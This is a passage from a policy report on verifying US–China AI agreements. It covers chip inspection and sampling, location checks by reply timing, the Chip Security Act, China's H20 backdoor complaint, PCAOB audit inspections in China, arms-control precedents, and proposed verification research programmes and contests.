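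A seal also can't show that the device was trustworthy when it arrived. For that, both sides would have to examine the design and confirm that the factory followed it. Ordinary tests are not enough. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that someone can alter a chip during design or manufacture so that the change has no effect in normal testing and becomes active only under rare conditions.

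The most reliable method is to take some of the chips apart. A laboratory removes one layer at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the layout the maker declared. It must then work out whether that layout does only what the maker claims. Companies already take chips apart this way to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping several copies at once, each down to a different layer.

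Dismantling destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Random sampling is much better at catching large-scale cheating than at ruling out espionage. If the operator needs 1,000 rigged chips out of 10,000 to hide a useful amount of training, dismantling 29 random chips gives a 95% chance of including a rigged one. At $30,000 each, those chips cost less than $900,000. But if the operator fears that the maker has hidden a spying function in a single chip, dismantling 29 gives only a 0.3% chance of including that chip. To get a 50% chance, the operator would have to destroy half of its chips.

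If the maker has put a hidden function in every chip, any sample will contain it, but a laboratory still has to recognise it among billions of ordinary parts. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Possible attacks include adding malicious components from other suppliers and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. Nobody can fix either once the chips are in use.

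### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location is the simplest fact that a chip could report, and the United States may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. In the method that El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes, several servers in known places send messages to a chip and time its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

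200,000 × t / 2 kilometres,

because the signal has to go there and back. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal somehow travelled at the full speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 km.

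Network delays, whether accidental or added by an operator, can make a chip seem further away but not nearer. A reply after 25 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 2,500 km of the server, so it could be in Hainan. It could also be in Singapore on a bad connection, so the reply is not evidence of smuggling. A second server closer to the chip might settle the question.

The method locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself. If smugglers extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could respond in the chip's place while the chip worked in China. A chip that never goes online can't respond, so inspectors would have to treat a long silence as a reason to visit. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip, which matters when Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

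Some companies already use similar methods. Alphabet has reportedly tracked its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that many foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location partly from communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch counted worldwide.

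Fleet Intelligence collects data through an open-source program on the customer's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which leaves out the H100. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations during audits. Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but has announced no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

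### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reported that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

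The committee's version of the act lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections and timing signals, so chips might not have to report their location electronically. This version doesn't require makers to add a remote off switch, and the department could waive some rules that harmed American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that timing signals would be the cheapest option.

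Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia's own representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster admits they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory suggests that at least basic tracking is practical.

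The deadlines are slow for anyone worried about AI in the next few years. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a first mechanism. It allows two years to study better ones and two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, stronger protection might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, also notes that periodic inspections need not be surprise visits. An operator who knew the date could borrow chips to replace missing ones.

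The act would also allow the government to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, much like the register of American chips mentioned earlier. The Institute for Progress supports the act as a way to stop smuggling, and that purpose is likely to make China suspicious of the same technology in an arms control agreement.

### China's complaint about the H20

China made its suspicion public less than three months after Congress received the bill. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip and to provide evidence. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Washington had stopped its sale in April and agreed in July to allow it again.

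In its notice, the regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. But the American proposals were real. According to Tom's Hardware, Foster had told Reuters in May that he wanted chips to report their location and, eventually, to stop working without the right export licence.

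Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's website that the chips contained no kill switches or spyware. He argued that building them in would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the user can see and manage.

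China could not show that the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia could not rule one out. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the chip, perhaps because they feared surveillance, wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, or both. The complaint is therefore poor evidence about the chip, but good evidence of how China's government is likely to respond if Washington designs a checking function on its own and puts it into chips for China.

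American policy since then has made Nvidia's assurances harder for China to rely on. The software that Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to use is visible but no longer optional for them. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to confirm a licence before connecting. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that a chip that only reports its location today might do more after a future update.

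Still, the dispute doesn't show that China would reject all hardware with American parts. Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented American chips in large numbers because they found them worth the risk. The H20 complaint also concerned a one-sided measure to enforce export controls. China would have more reason to accept a device that it had helped design and that American data centres also had to install.

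### Monitors that both sides can take apart

Devices fitted around existing chips, such as the network taps and current sensors in the previous section, would be easier for both sides to accept. They could work with Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and neither country would have to trust a report from the other's AI chip. Because each device does only one job, its design can be much simpler than an AI chip's, and engineers from both countries can read all of it.

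Monitors should also be cheap enough to dismantle in large numbers. Suppose a data centre needs one monitor for each of its 1,250 machines. The checking side delivers 2,500, and the checked side picks half at random to take apart. If ten of the monitors contain a hidden transmitter, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. If only one does, the chance is 50%. Getting those odds with the AI chips would mean destroying 5,000 of them. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 each, the dismantled monitors would cost $1.25 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centre's AI chips.

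Baker and colleagues would also keep monitors off the internet and limit how much data they can send out, so that a rigged monitor would have trouble passing secrets to its maker. Cankaya and colleagues go further, with a network tap design that needs no processor that both sides trust.

The monitors also have technical limits. Traffic between AI chips can reach a terabyte a second, and companies often keep the designs of these connections secret, so adding taps there would be very difficult. Taps between servers would be easier to add, but even at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could record only samples. Confidential computing can also prevent the taps from checking traffic, because it encrypts the data. The operator would have to turn off that protection or share the keys with trusted machines that it supervises.

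The trusted cluster that analyses the recordings might need AI chips too, and one country or the other will have made them. But the two sides can divide control over the cluster. The checking side supplies and guards the machines, so it can be confident that their results haven't been tampered with. The checked side controls the building and every connection out of it, so a hidden function in the chips would have no easy way to send data back to the checking side. Controlling every outside connection is much easier for a small cluster than for a data centre that serves millions of customers.

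## Inspections that China has accepted and refused

The monitors and trusted clusters in the previous section are useful only if China lets foreigners install them and come back to check them. China has granted some similar requests over the decades and refused others. The closest precedent is in accounting. Since 2022, American inspectors have examined the files of Chinese auditors to see whether the auditors follow American rules. Before that, China had kept the inspectors out for almost 20 years.

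### Why China kept its audit papers at home

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors choose an audit and read the working papers, in which the auditor records what it checked and found. For example, if the auditor claims to have confirmed that a client has $100 million in the bank, the papers should contain the bank's reply.

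The board inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China resisted its inspections. Chinese law requires companies to keep records of their business in China within the country, and laws on state secrets and national security restrict foreigners' access to audit papers (The Accountant). China added restrictions in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the board soon decided it was not seeing enough, and the talks stalled.

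In December 2021 the PCAOB described a pattern in which Chinese authorities said they could give access only under a cooperation agreement, then took positions that prevented the two sides from completing such agreements or China from fully carrying them out. According to Mondaq, the PCAOB had by then never completed a full inspection of an auditor based in mainland China. AI negotiators should therefore not read too much into a signed memorandum or a pilot visit.

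### A deadline with a penalty

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Later that year Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, if the board found for three years in a row that a government was blocking its inspections. About 200 Chinese companies, together worth $1.3 trillion, risked a ban.

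China began to cooperate before it signed an agreement. The board opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong auditors in March 2022, and China's securities regulator started passing on documents in April. The two governments' regulators signed the agreement on 26 August. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law probably prompted China to sign, since Chinese companies still wanted American capital. The US stock market was 2.6 times the size of China's and Hong Kong's combined.

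Sceptics of arms control argue that governments often fail to punish the breaches they detect, and the law partly solves this problem. Once the board found that China was refusing access, a trading ban would follow unless China gave way in time. The board did not have to prove that any Chinese company had lied.

China also put some of its most sensitive companies beyond the inspectors' reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but leaving also let them avoid future inspections. If an AI agreement covered only some data centres, a state could similarly avoid inspection by moving sensitive work to data centres that were not covered.

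### Two accounts of one agreement

The agreement's text is still secret, reportedly at China's request. The SEC's *Statement of Protocol* calls the agreement the most detailed the board has reached with any country. The Congressional Research Service compared the two governments' public statements and showed that they described the agreement differently.

| Question | American account | Chinese account |
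|---|---|---|
| Who picks the audits? | The PCAOB alone | The two sides plan inspections through "thorough communications" |
| Who conducts interviews? | The PCAOB has direct access to the auditors' staff | Chinese officials take part |
| How do documents reach the inspectors? | The PCAOB can transfer whatever it needs | Chinese officials obtain the documents and hand them over, under Chinese data laws |
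| What about sensitive data? | Inspectors see everything, but some of it only under a "view only" procedure | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect it |

The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* says the "view only" procedure covers a limited set of restricted data, including personal details, which inspectors may look at in private. The Congressional Research Service worried that China could use its role to slow the inspections or steer them away from sensitive companies. It was unclear from the statements whose version would be followed in practice.

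### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The board tested the agreement from September to November 2022. It sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong to inspect eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB (2022), the inspectors deliberately picked types of client that China had previously put off limits, such as large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork, the inspectors added another audit.

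The board's staff read thousands of pages and interviewed everyone they asked to see. The board set two deadlines for China to transfer documents that the staff could keep, and China met both. The board reported that China had withheld and redacted nothing. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before allowed audit records to leave the mainland for inspection.

Chinese officials were closely involved in the process. The securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear, using a list the board had sent about two months before the testimony. China also sent regulators to Hong Kong to assist, though it was unclear whether they would attend every step, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit* (2022). An auditor's employee might speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room.

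The PCAOB reported in May 2023 that its inspectors had found serious failings in seven of the eight audits. In each, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the client's accounts or financial controls. The board said that such high failure rates were common when it inspected a country for the first time.

The failings are also fairly good evidence that the papers were genuine, because anyone who had cleaned up the files for foreign readers would probably have removed more of the problems. But the board could not rule out a few missing pages, and it had its own reasons to call the test a success. The sample was also small. If Chinese officials had doctored the files of ten out of 200 companies, eight random picks would have had only a 34% chance of including at least one of the ten. Picking sensitive companies on purpose should have improved those odds.

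### Four years later

China continued to allow inspections after the first ones in 2022, and it also tolerated penalties against people and firms based there. The two auditors that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 had clients that made up 40% of the relevant market by share value, and the board expected its inspections to cover 99% by the end of 2023. In November 2023 it fined three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it barred a small Hong Kong firm over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

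Some American politicians still think China has too much control over inspections. In a July 2025 letter, Senator Rick Scott and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the agreement lets Beijing control access to auditors and withhold certain kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). The letter gives no example of a file that China has withheld. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would examine whether access was really "robust" (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

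The board must reconsider at least once a year whether China is obstructing it. In December 2025 it had no finding of obstruction in effect. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis became the first chairman of the board to visit mainland China, where he watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it had not lowered its standards for China. The inspectors had begun with papers brought to Hong Kong, and by then they were also working on the mainland.

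The United States nearly ended the arrangement itself. A 2025 budget bill would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The investor group MIAG (2025) opposed the plan in a letter, warning that it would end the inspections in China. The board survived, but an AI inspectorate could face the same problem if an agreement named one agency and Congress later closed it.

### Chemical, nuclear and test-ban inspections

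China's arms control record is longer but harder to interpret, because most of these arrangements let China decide what inspectors could see.

The strictest inspections that China has accepted are those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined when the treaty took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited China hundreds of times. They check former weapons facilities, ordinary chemical plants, and the destruction of weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China in the Second World War. The OPCW picks which chemical plants to visit from those that China declares. By joining, China gained Japan's commitment to pay for the clean-up and avoided the limits on chemical trade that members impose on non-members.

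The convention also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site that another member has not declared, but none has ever done so. The US State Department has said in its compliance reports that it cannot certify that China meets all its obligations, partly because of Chinese research on drugs that could be used as weapons. Inspections of declared sites have gone smoothly, but they have not resolved the doubts about undeclared activity.

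China had some reason to be wary of challenges. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied this but eventually let a Saudi team search the cargo in a Saudi port, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. The United States did not apologise, and Chinese officials still remember the affair as a humiliation. But the case also shows that China may accept an intrusive search on neutral ground to clear its name.

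Nuclear safeguards in China are much weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including China and the United States, keep nuclear weapons, so both accept inspections only as a gesture. Under an agreement in force since 1989, China lists certain civilian plants. The IAEA may inspect any plant on the list but visits only a few, and China can remove plants from it. The arrangement improved China's standing with foreign suppliers of nuclear technology. It was never meant to show how many weapons China has, and China faces no penalty for offering less. In the late 2010s, China stopped publishing the yearly figures on civilian plutonium that it had reported voluntarily.

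China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States. The treaty set up a worldwide network of sensors that detect the shaking, sound and radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion. Negotiators wrote the locations into the treaty, and China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. The first Chinese station was not certified until December 2016, 20 years after China signed. Data from Chinese stations then stopped until August 2019. The treaty organisation could still use stations in other countries because the sensors work from a distance, but taps and current sensors inside a data centre would have no such backup.

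### Export checks and the promise on hacking

American officials also visit Chinese companies to check how they use sensitive American goods. A company that buys a machine for civilian research, for example, should be able to show that it still has the machine and hasn't passed it to the army. The Americans choose the company, and China's commerce ministry arranges the visit and sends someone along. In return, Chinese buyers keep their access to American products.

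For about two years before late 2022, the ministry held up these visits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department gave governments 60 days to allow a check before it could put the company on a list that makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it could move the company to a much stricter list. Visits soon resumed, and in August 2023 the department took 27 Chinese companies off the first list after completing its checks.

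As with the audits, but on a smaller scale, China delayed politely for years and stopped soon after refusal carried a deadline and a penalty. The checks still have an obvious weakness, because the ministry knows about each visit in advance and a company could borrow the missing goods for a day.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement provided for no inspections, so each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check compliance. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and threatened sanctions before the agreement.

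The evidence on whether China kept the promise is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. China was reorganising its army at the time, and the remaining hackers may have become better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said that it had seen new attempts against American companies within weeks of the promise. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were openly saying that China had broken the agreement. Compliance was also hard to judge because spying on a foreign company for national security did not break the promise, and investigators can rarely tell from a break-in who will use the stolen files.

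### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who chose what to inspect | What China gained or stood to lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit papers | The PCAOB | Access to American investors | Chinese officials handle documents and witnesses |
| Chemical weapons | The OPCW, mostly among declared sites | Chemical trade and a Japanese clean-up | Nobody uses challenge inspections |
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, from a list China writes | Standing with nuclear suppliers | China can remove sites |
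| Test-ban stations | Negotiators, in the treaty | Worldwide data and limits on rivals' tests | Slow construction and gaps in data |
| Export checks | Washington | Access to American goods | Delays and advance notice |
| Promise on hacking | Nobody | Relief from threatened sanctions | No inspections, and a rule about motive |

China has sometimes let foreign inspectors in. It opened its audit files and resumed export checks when Washington credibly threatened it with near-term losses for refusing, and when the inspections did not touch its most important military secrets. Six cases are too few to show which condition mattered more. In both of the clearest successes, Chinese companies also wanted something that only the United States could supply.

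It is harder to say whether China keeps its agreements. It has apparently kept the audit agreement for four years, under a threat that Congress made more urgent in December 2022 by cutting the deadline from three years to two. It seems to have kept its promise on hacking less well as relations with the United States worsened. An AI agreement would probably need a penalty that doesn't depend on the two governments being on good terms.

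### From audit files to data centres

Several features of the audit inspections would suit AI inspections. The inspectors chose their own sample, as recomputation requires. They read restricted data but could not take it away as freely as usual, and a trusted cluster could reveal even less by releasing only a verdict. The board declared that access was complete only after it had asked for the files most likely to cause trouble. AI inspectors could likewise start with the data centres where they most expect China to refuse access.

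Washington would have only part of this leverage over AI. Chinese companies rent many of their chips abroad, and Washington could make inspections a condition of renting from American cloud companies. Such a rule would closely resemble the audit law, but it would not cover the chips that Chinese companies make at home. Washington has also already used up much of its leverage over chip sales.

Audits also avoid the problem of hidden sites. A Chinese company that wants American investors has to make itself known, and one that stays out of American markets does not break the rules. A secret data centre, by contrast, would break an AI agreement because nobody had declared it.

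A data centre's secrets also matter more than those in an auditor's papers, which might contain a few facts about a state oil company's contracts that Beijing would rather keep private. A data centre may hold the weights of the country's best model, customers' data and work for the army. China could allow audit papers to be taken to Hong Kong, but inspectors who want to count chips or clamp a sensor to a power cable have to visit the data centre. The recent audit work in Shanghai is a modest precedent for such visits.

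AI inspectors would also need different skills. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) contrast AI with sarin, a nerve gas. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors need only establish that it is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Checking compliance with a rule about chip-hours would take fewer of these engineers than checking compliance with a rule about what models can do.

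### Chinese secrecy and data laws

Chinese law gives officials many grounds for refusing an inspection. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. It also limits transfers out of the mainland, including to Hong Kong. The counter-espionage law, which China widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security but does not define these precisely. An engineer who explained a training log to a foreign inspector could be committing a crime unless the government had approved the conversation.

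The same kinds of law obstructed audit inspections, but China worked around them once it wanted to. In 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must lead on-site inspections, and revised rules took effect in 2023. The laws are therefore less of an obstacle when the government has decided to comply. But they still let officials reopen the question of access with each request, by declaring a particular file a state secret. An AI agreement could reduce that risk by listing in advance what China will hand over, such as fingerprints of records and the verdicts of a trusted cluster, and by requiring China to pass a law permitting the handover.

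China already inspects its own networks. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), police rules that took effect in October 2026 let officers test systems remotely with three days' notice and bring in outside technicians, whom the police must vet and bind to secrecy. Officers also check whether operators keep the required logs. Foreign inspectors could ask for similar powers under similar secrecy duties, but they would need to visit more often. The rules allow only one routine on-site visit a year to the most important networks, and a forbidden training run could be over within days.

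### Chinese inspectors in American data centres

The United States has often objected to inspections for the same reasons as China. In the 1980s it backed away from "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the convention, until defectors exposed the programme.

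The United States keeps exceptions even where it accepts inspectors. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate approved the convention on the condition that no chemical samples leave the country for analysis. Like China, the United States offers the IAEA only civilian nuclear sites, and it can exclude anything it connects with national security. An American negotiator who demanded unrestricted access to Chinese data centres would be asking for more than the United States has usually given inspectors.

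American AI developers are private companies with a constitutional right to object to searches. Under the US chemical weapons law, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant, and Congress would probably have to pass a similar rule for AI. Many of these companies also work for the US armed forces, and US officials worry that Chinese spies will steal model weights. It seems very unlikely that any administration would soon let Chinese officials read a leading company's code or question its researchers.

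More limited access is easier to imagine. The United States let Soviet inspectors monitor a missile factory in Utah for years, and OPCW inspectors regularly visit American chemical plants. A neutral inspectorate that counted chips and guarded sealed monitors in commercial data centres would ask for access closer to this than to a tour of a research laboratory. The chemical weapons treaty also lets each country reject individual inspectors in advance, a provision that might reassure both governments.

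*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. The audit inspections grew in roughly this way, from eight sets of papers in Hong Kong to regular inspections that extend to the mainland. China's account of the agreement calls it "reciprocal", but so far only Americans have inspected the other side's files, and few of them have had to consider what it would mean for Chinese inspectors to examine OpenAI's.

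## Proposed research programmes: their tasks, costs and precedents

Few people are building the equipment that inspectors would need in an American or Chinese data centre. The Institute for Progress puts the number of researchers in the field at barely 50. By that count, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for such tools, had about 26 times as many signers as the field has researchers.

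### Current projects and funding

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces AI verification research to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, published a month before the release of GPT-3. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is now building a pilot that combines several of the methods described earlier. Its engineers are putting network taps on a rack of H200 chips and re-running some of the recorded work, using DiFR to allow for rounding differences. They are also working on memory wipes, which would clear any undeclared model from a machine's memory.

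Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers for a red team, a group whose job is to break a system. A government pays the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This should produce better evidence than most earlier tests, in which researchers mainly tried to defeat their own methods. Amodo's account includes no results from either project and is partly an appeal for more teams to join.

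Philanthropists have paid for some of the research. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered between $2 million and $10 million for work on AI hardware that can help verify how it is used. Longview favoured devices that engineers could add to existing chips within one to five years. It also invited teams to build tamper-resistant enclosures and to attack the security features of existing chips.

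Longview distinguished three kinds of opponent. Checking an ordinary company that isn't looking for ways to cheat requires no special hardware. A state that breaks the rules openly will probably defeat any device in its possession. Special hardware is most useful against a state that wants to cheat but fears exposure, which would describe China fairly well if it signed an agreement and then had doubts. However, Longview gave low priority to direct work on finding backdoors. That makes sense for enforcing export controls, since the US government broadly trusts American chips, but in an agreement between rivals, hidden functions are one of both sides' main worries.

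Britain is putting more public money into a related field. *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme from the country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which will pay for tools that let AI agents deal securely with other agents they have no reason to trust. Some of the cryptography might be useful for treaties, but the programme is about agents acting for their users and does not address how states could check each other's data centres.

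In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing resources to British AI safety research over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. They are meant for testing AI agents. Verification engineers need machines they can open and rewire, so remote computing time would help them only with software. Chinese researchers have written about verification with foreign colleagues, but there is no good public estimate of what China spends on it.

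### The consortium

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an August report from the Institute for Progress, contains the most detailed plan for expanding this work. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), to be led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. No organisation is now responsible for making sure that verification tools are ready if governments need them soon.

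AIVEC would first decide what its members want to be able to verify, and by when. It would then draw up a schedule for the technology, give grants to research teams, and tell diplomats what an agreement could realistically include. Choosing targets early is important because, as Amodo points out, some tools can check several rules while others work for only one. A team might spend two years developing a sensor that recognises AI training from electric current, then find that negotiators have agreed on a rule about safety tests, which the sensor would be little help in checking. Amodo is asking governments and companies which claims matter most to them.

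Philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, but the Institute thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. It might be the only way to get rival AI companies to work together closely, and officials know better than engineers what a treaty would have to verify. Involving officials from the start would also build confidence that the technology can work.

The consortium's first task would be to get hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack over $3 million. The Institute thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. AIVEC would ask AI and cloud companies to donate machines, then let researchers from government, industry and non-profits tamper with and break them, which few companies would allow on machines that serve customers.

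AIVEC would also run prize competitions funded by philanthropists, which a 2010 law allows federal agencies to do. The Institute suggests early prizes for recognising what a data centre is doing from power and temperature readings, even when the operator disguises it, and for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a result without revealing the model.

An earlier competition, ZPrize, paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average improvements in its categories ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and improvements reached 150 times in one category. Proving a 2,000-token answer, estimated earlier to take 41 days, would take just under four days with an 11-fold improvement and under seven hours with a 150-fold one. But the ZPrize contestants worked on different calculations, so their gains may not carry over. A prize could make proofs practical for occasional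 use, but probably not for routine use.

Prizes and testbeds would produce separate parts. To test whether they work together, AIVEC would coordinate a pilot data centre that can run leading models in a way outsiders can verify, at an acceptable cost. US intelligence agencies would try to cheat the system. The Institute expects that getting the design right will take a series of pilots.

Outside the consortium, the Institute wants two government agencies to pay for research that is too far from commercial use to attract companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would build complete prototypes that can withstand attack. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science, perhaps through its X-Labs initiative, which already has $1.5 billion to spend over ten years. Using X-Labs would require no new money from Congress, but verification proposals would have to compete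 with those from every other field seeking an X-Lab.

### A contest in cheating

The most original part of the plan is a contest in which teams sign mock agreements with each other and then try to break them. The Institute says that Lucid Computing and others are already developing the idea. The contest would work roughly as follows:

1. AI companies and governments suggest rules that a future agreement might contain.
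2. National AI institutes, companies and other teams submit designs for checking those rules, and judges look for flaws on paper.
3. Each of the best teams gets a cluster of less than one megawatt, on which it trains or runs real models.
4. The teams agree on a rule, such as "no training" or "nobody may run this particular model", and install monitoring equipment on their own clusters or, with permission, on each other's.
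5. A team wins money if it breaks the rule without detection, or proves that another team has broken it.

At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a cluster of this size could have up to about 700 chips. That would be a much larger test than most so far, since researchers have mostly tested current sensors on one chip at a time. The judges' review on paper also matters, because a live contest is unlikely to show what happens if someone blackmails an engineer or rigs a chip in the factory.

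The results could help show whether a method would deter cheating. In the earlier example, a state stops cheating when the chance of detection reaches 25%, 75% or 90%, depending on how much a secret lead is worth to it. If a method catches a share p of attempts, the chance that it catches n attempts in a row is pⁿ. A method that caught only 90% of attempts would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight successes would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. Eleven straight successes would be enough for the 75% threshold, and three for the 25% threshold.

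These numbers assume that the attempts are independent and as good as a real state's, which they won't be. The Institute says it is virtually impossible for a mock contest to match what the best national intelligence services could do. A method may therefore be inadequate even if it passes the contest, and almost certainly is if it fails.

The prize rules should also discourage false accusations. Contestants know that other teams are paid to cheat, so they can accuse them with little risk of being wrong. Under a real agreement, most alarms might be false, and wrong accusations could destroy the deal. Organisers could therefore require some teams to comply in each round and fine anyone who accuses them.

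Britain's programme is a model for such a contest. ARIA plans an "arena" in which AI agents score points for completing tasks and for keeping to security rules, while red teams try only to make the other agents break those rules. It has set aside an initial £8 million for prizes, including £250,000 each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. In its February 2026 call, ARIA expected the arena to open by the last quarter of the year. A contest with real chips would take longer to set up, because the chips have to be delivered and wired.

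### Problems the plans might miss

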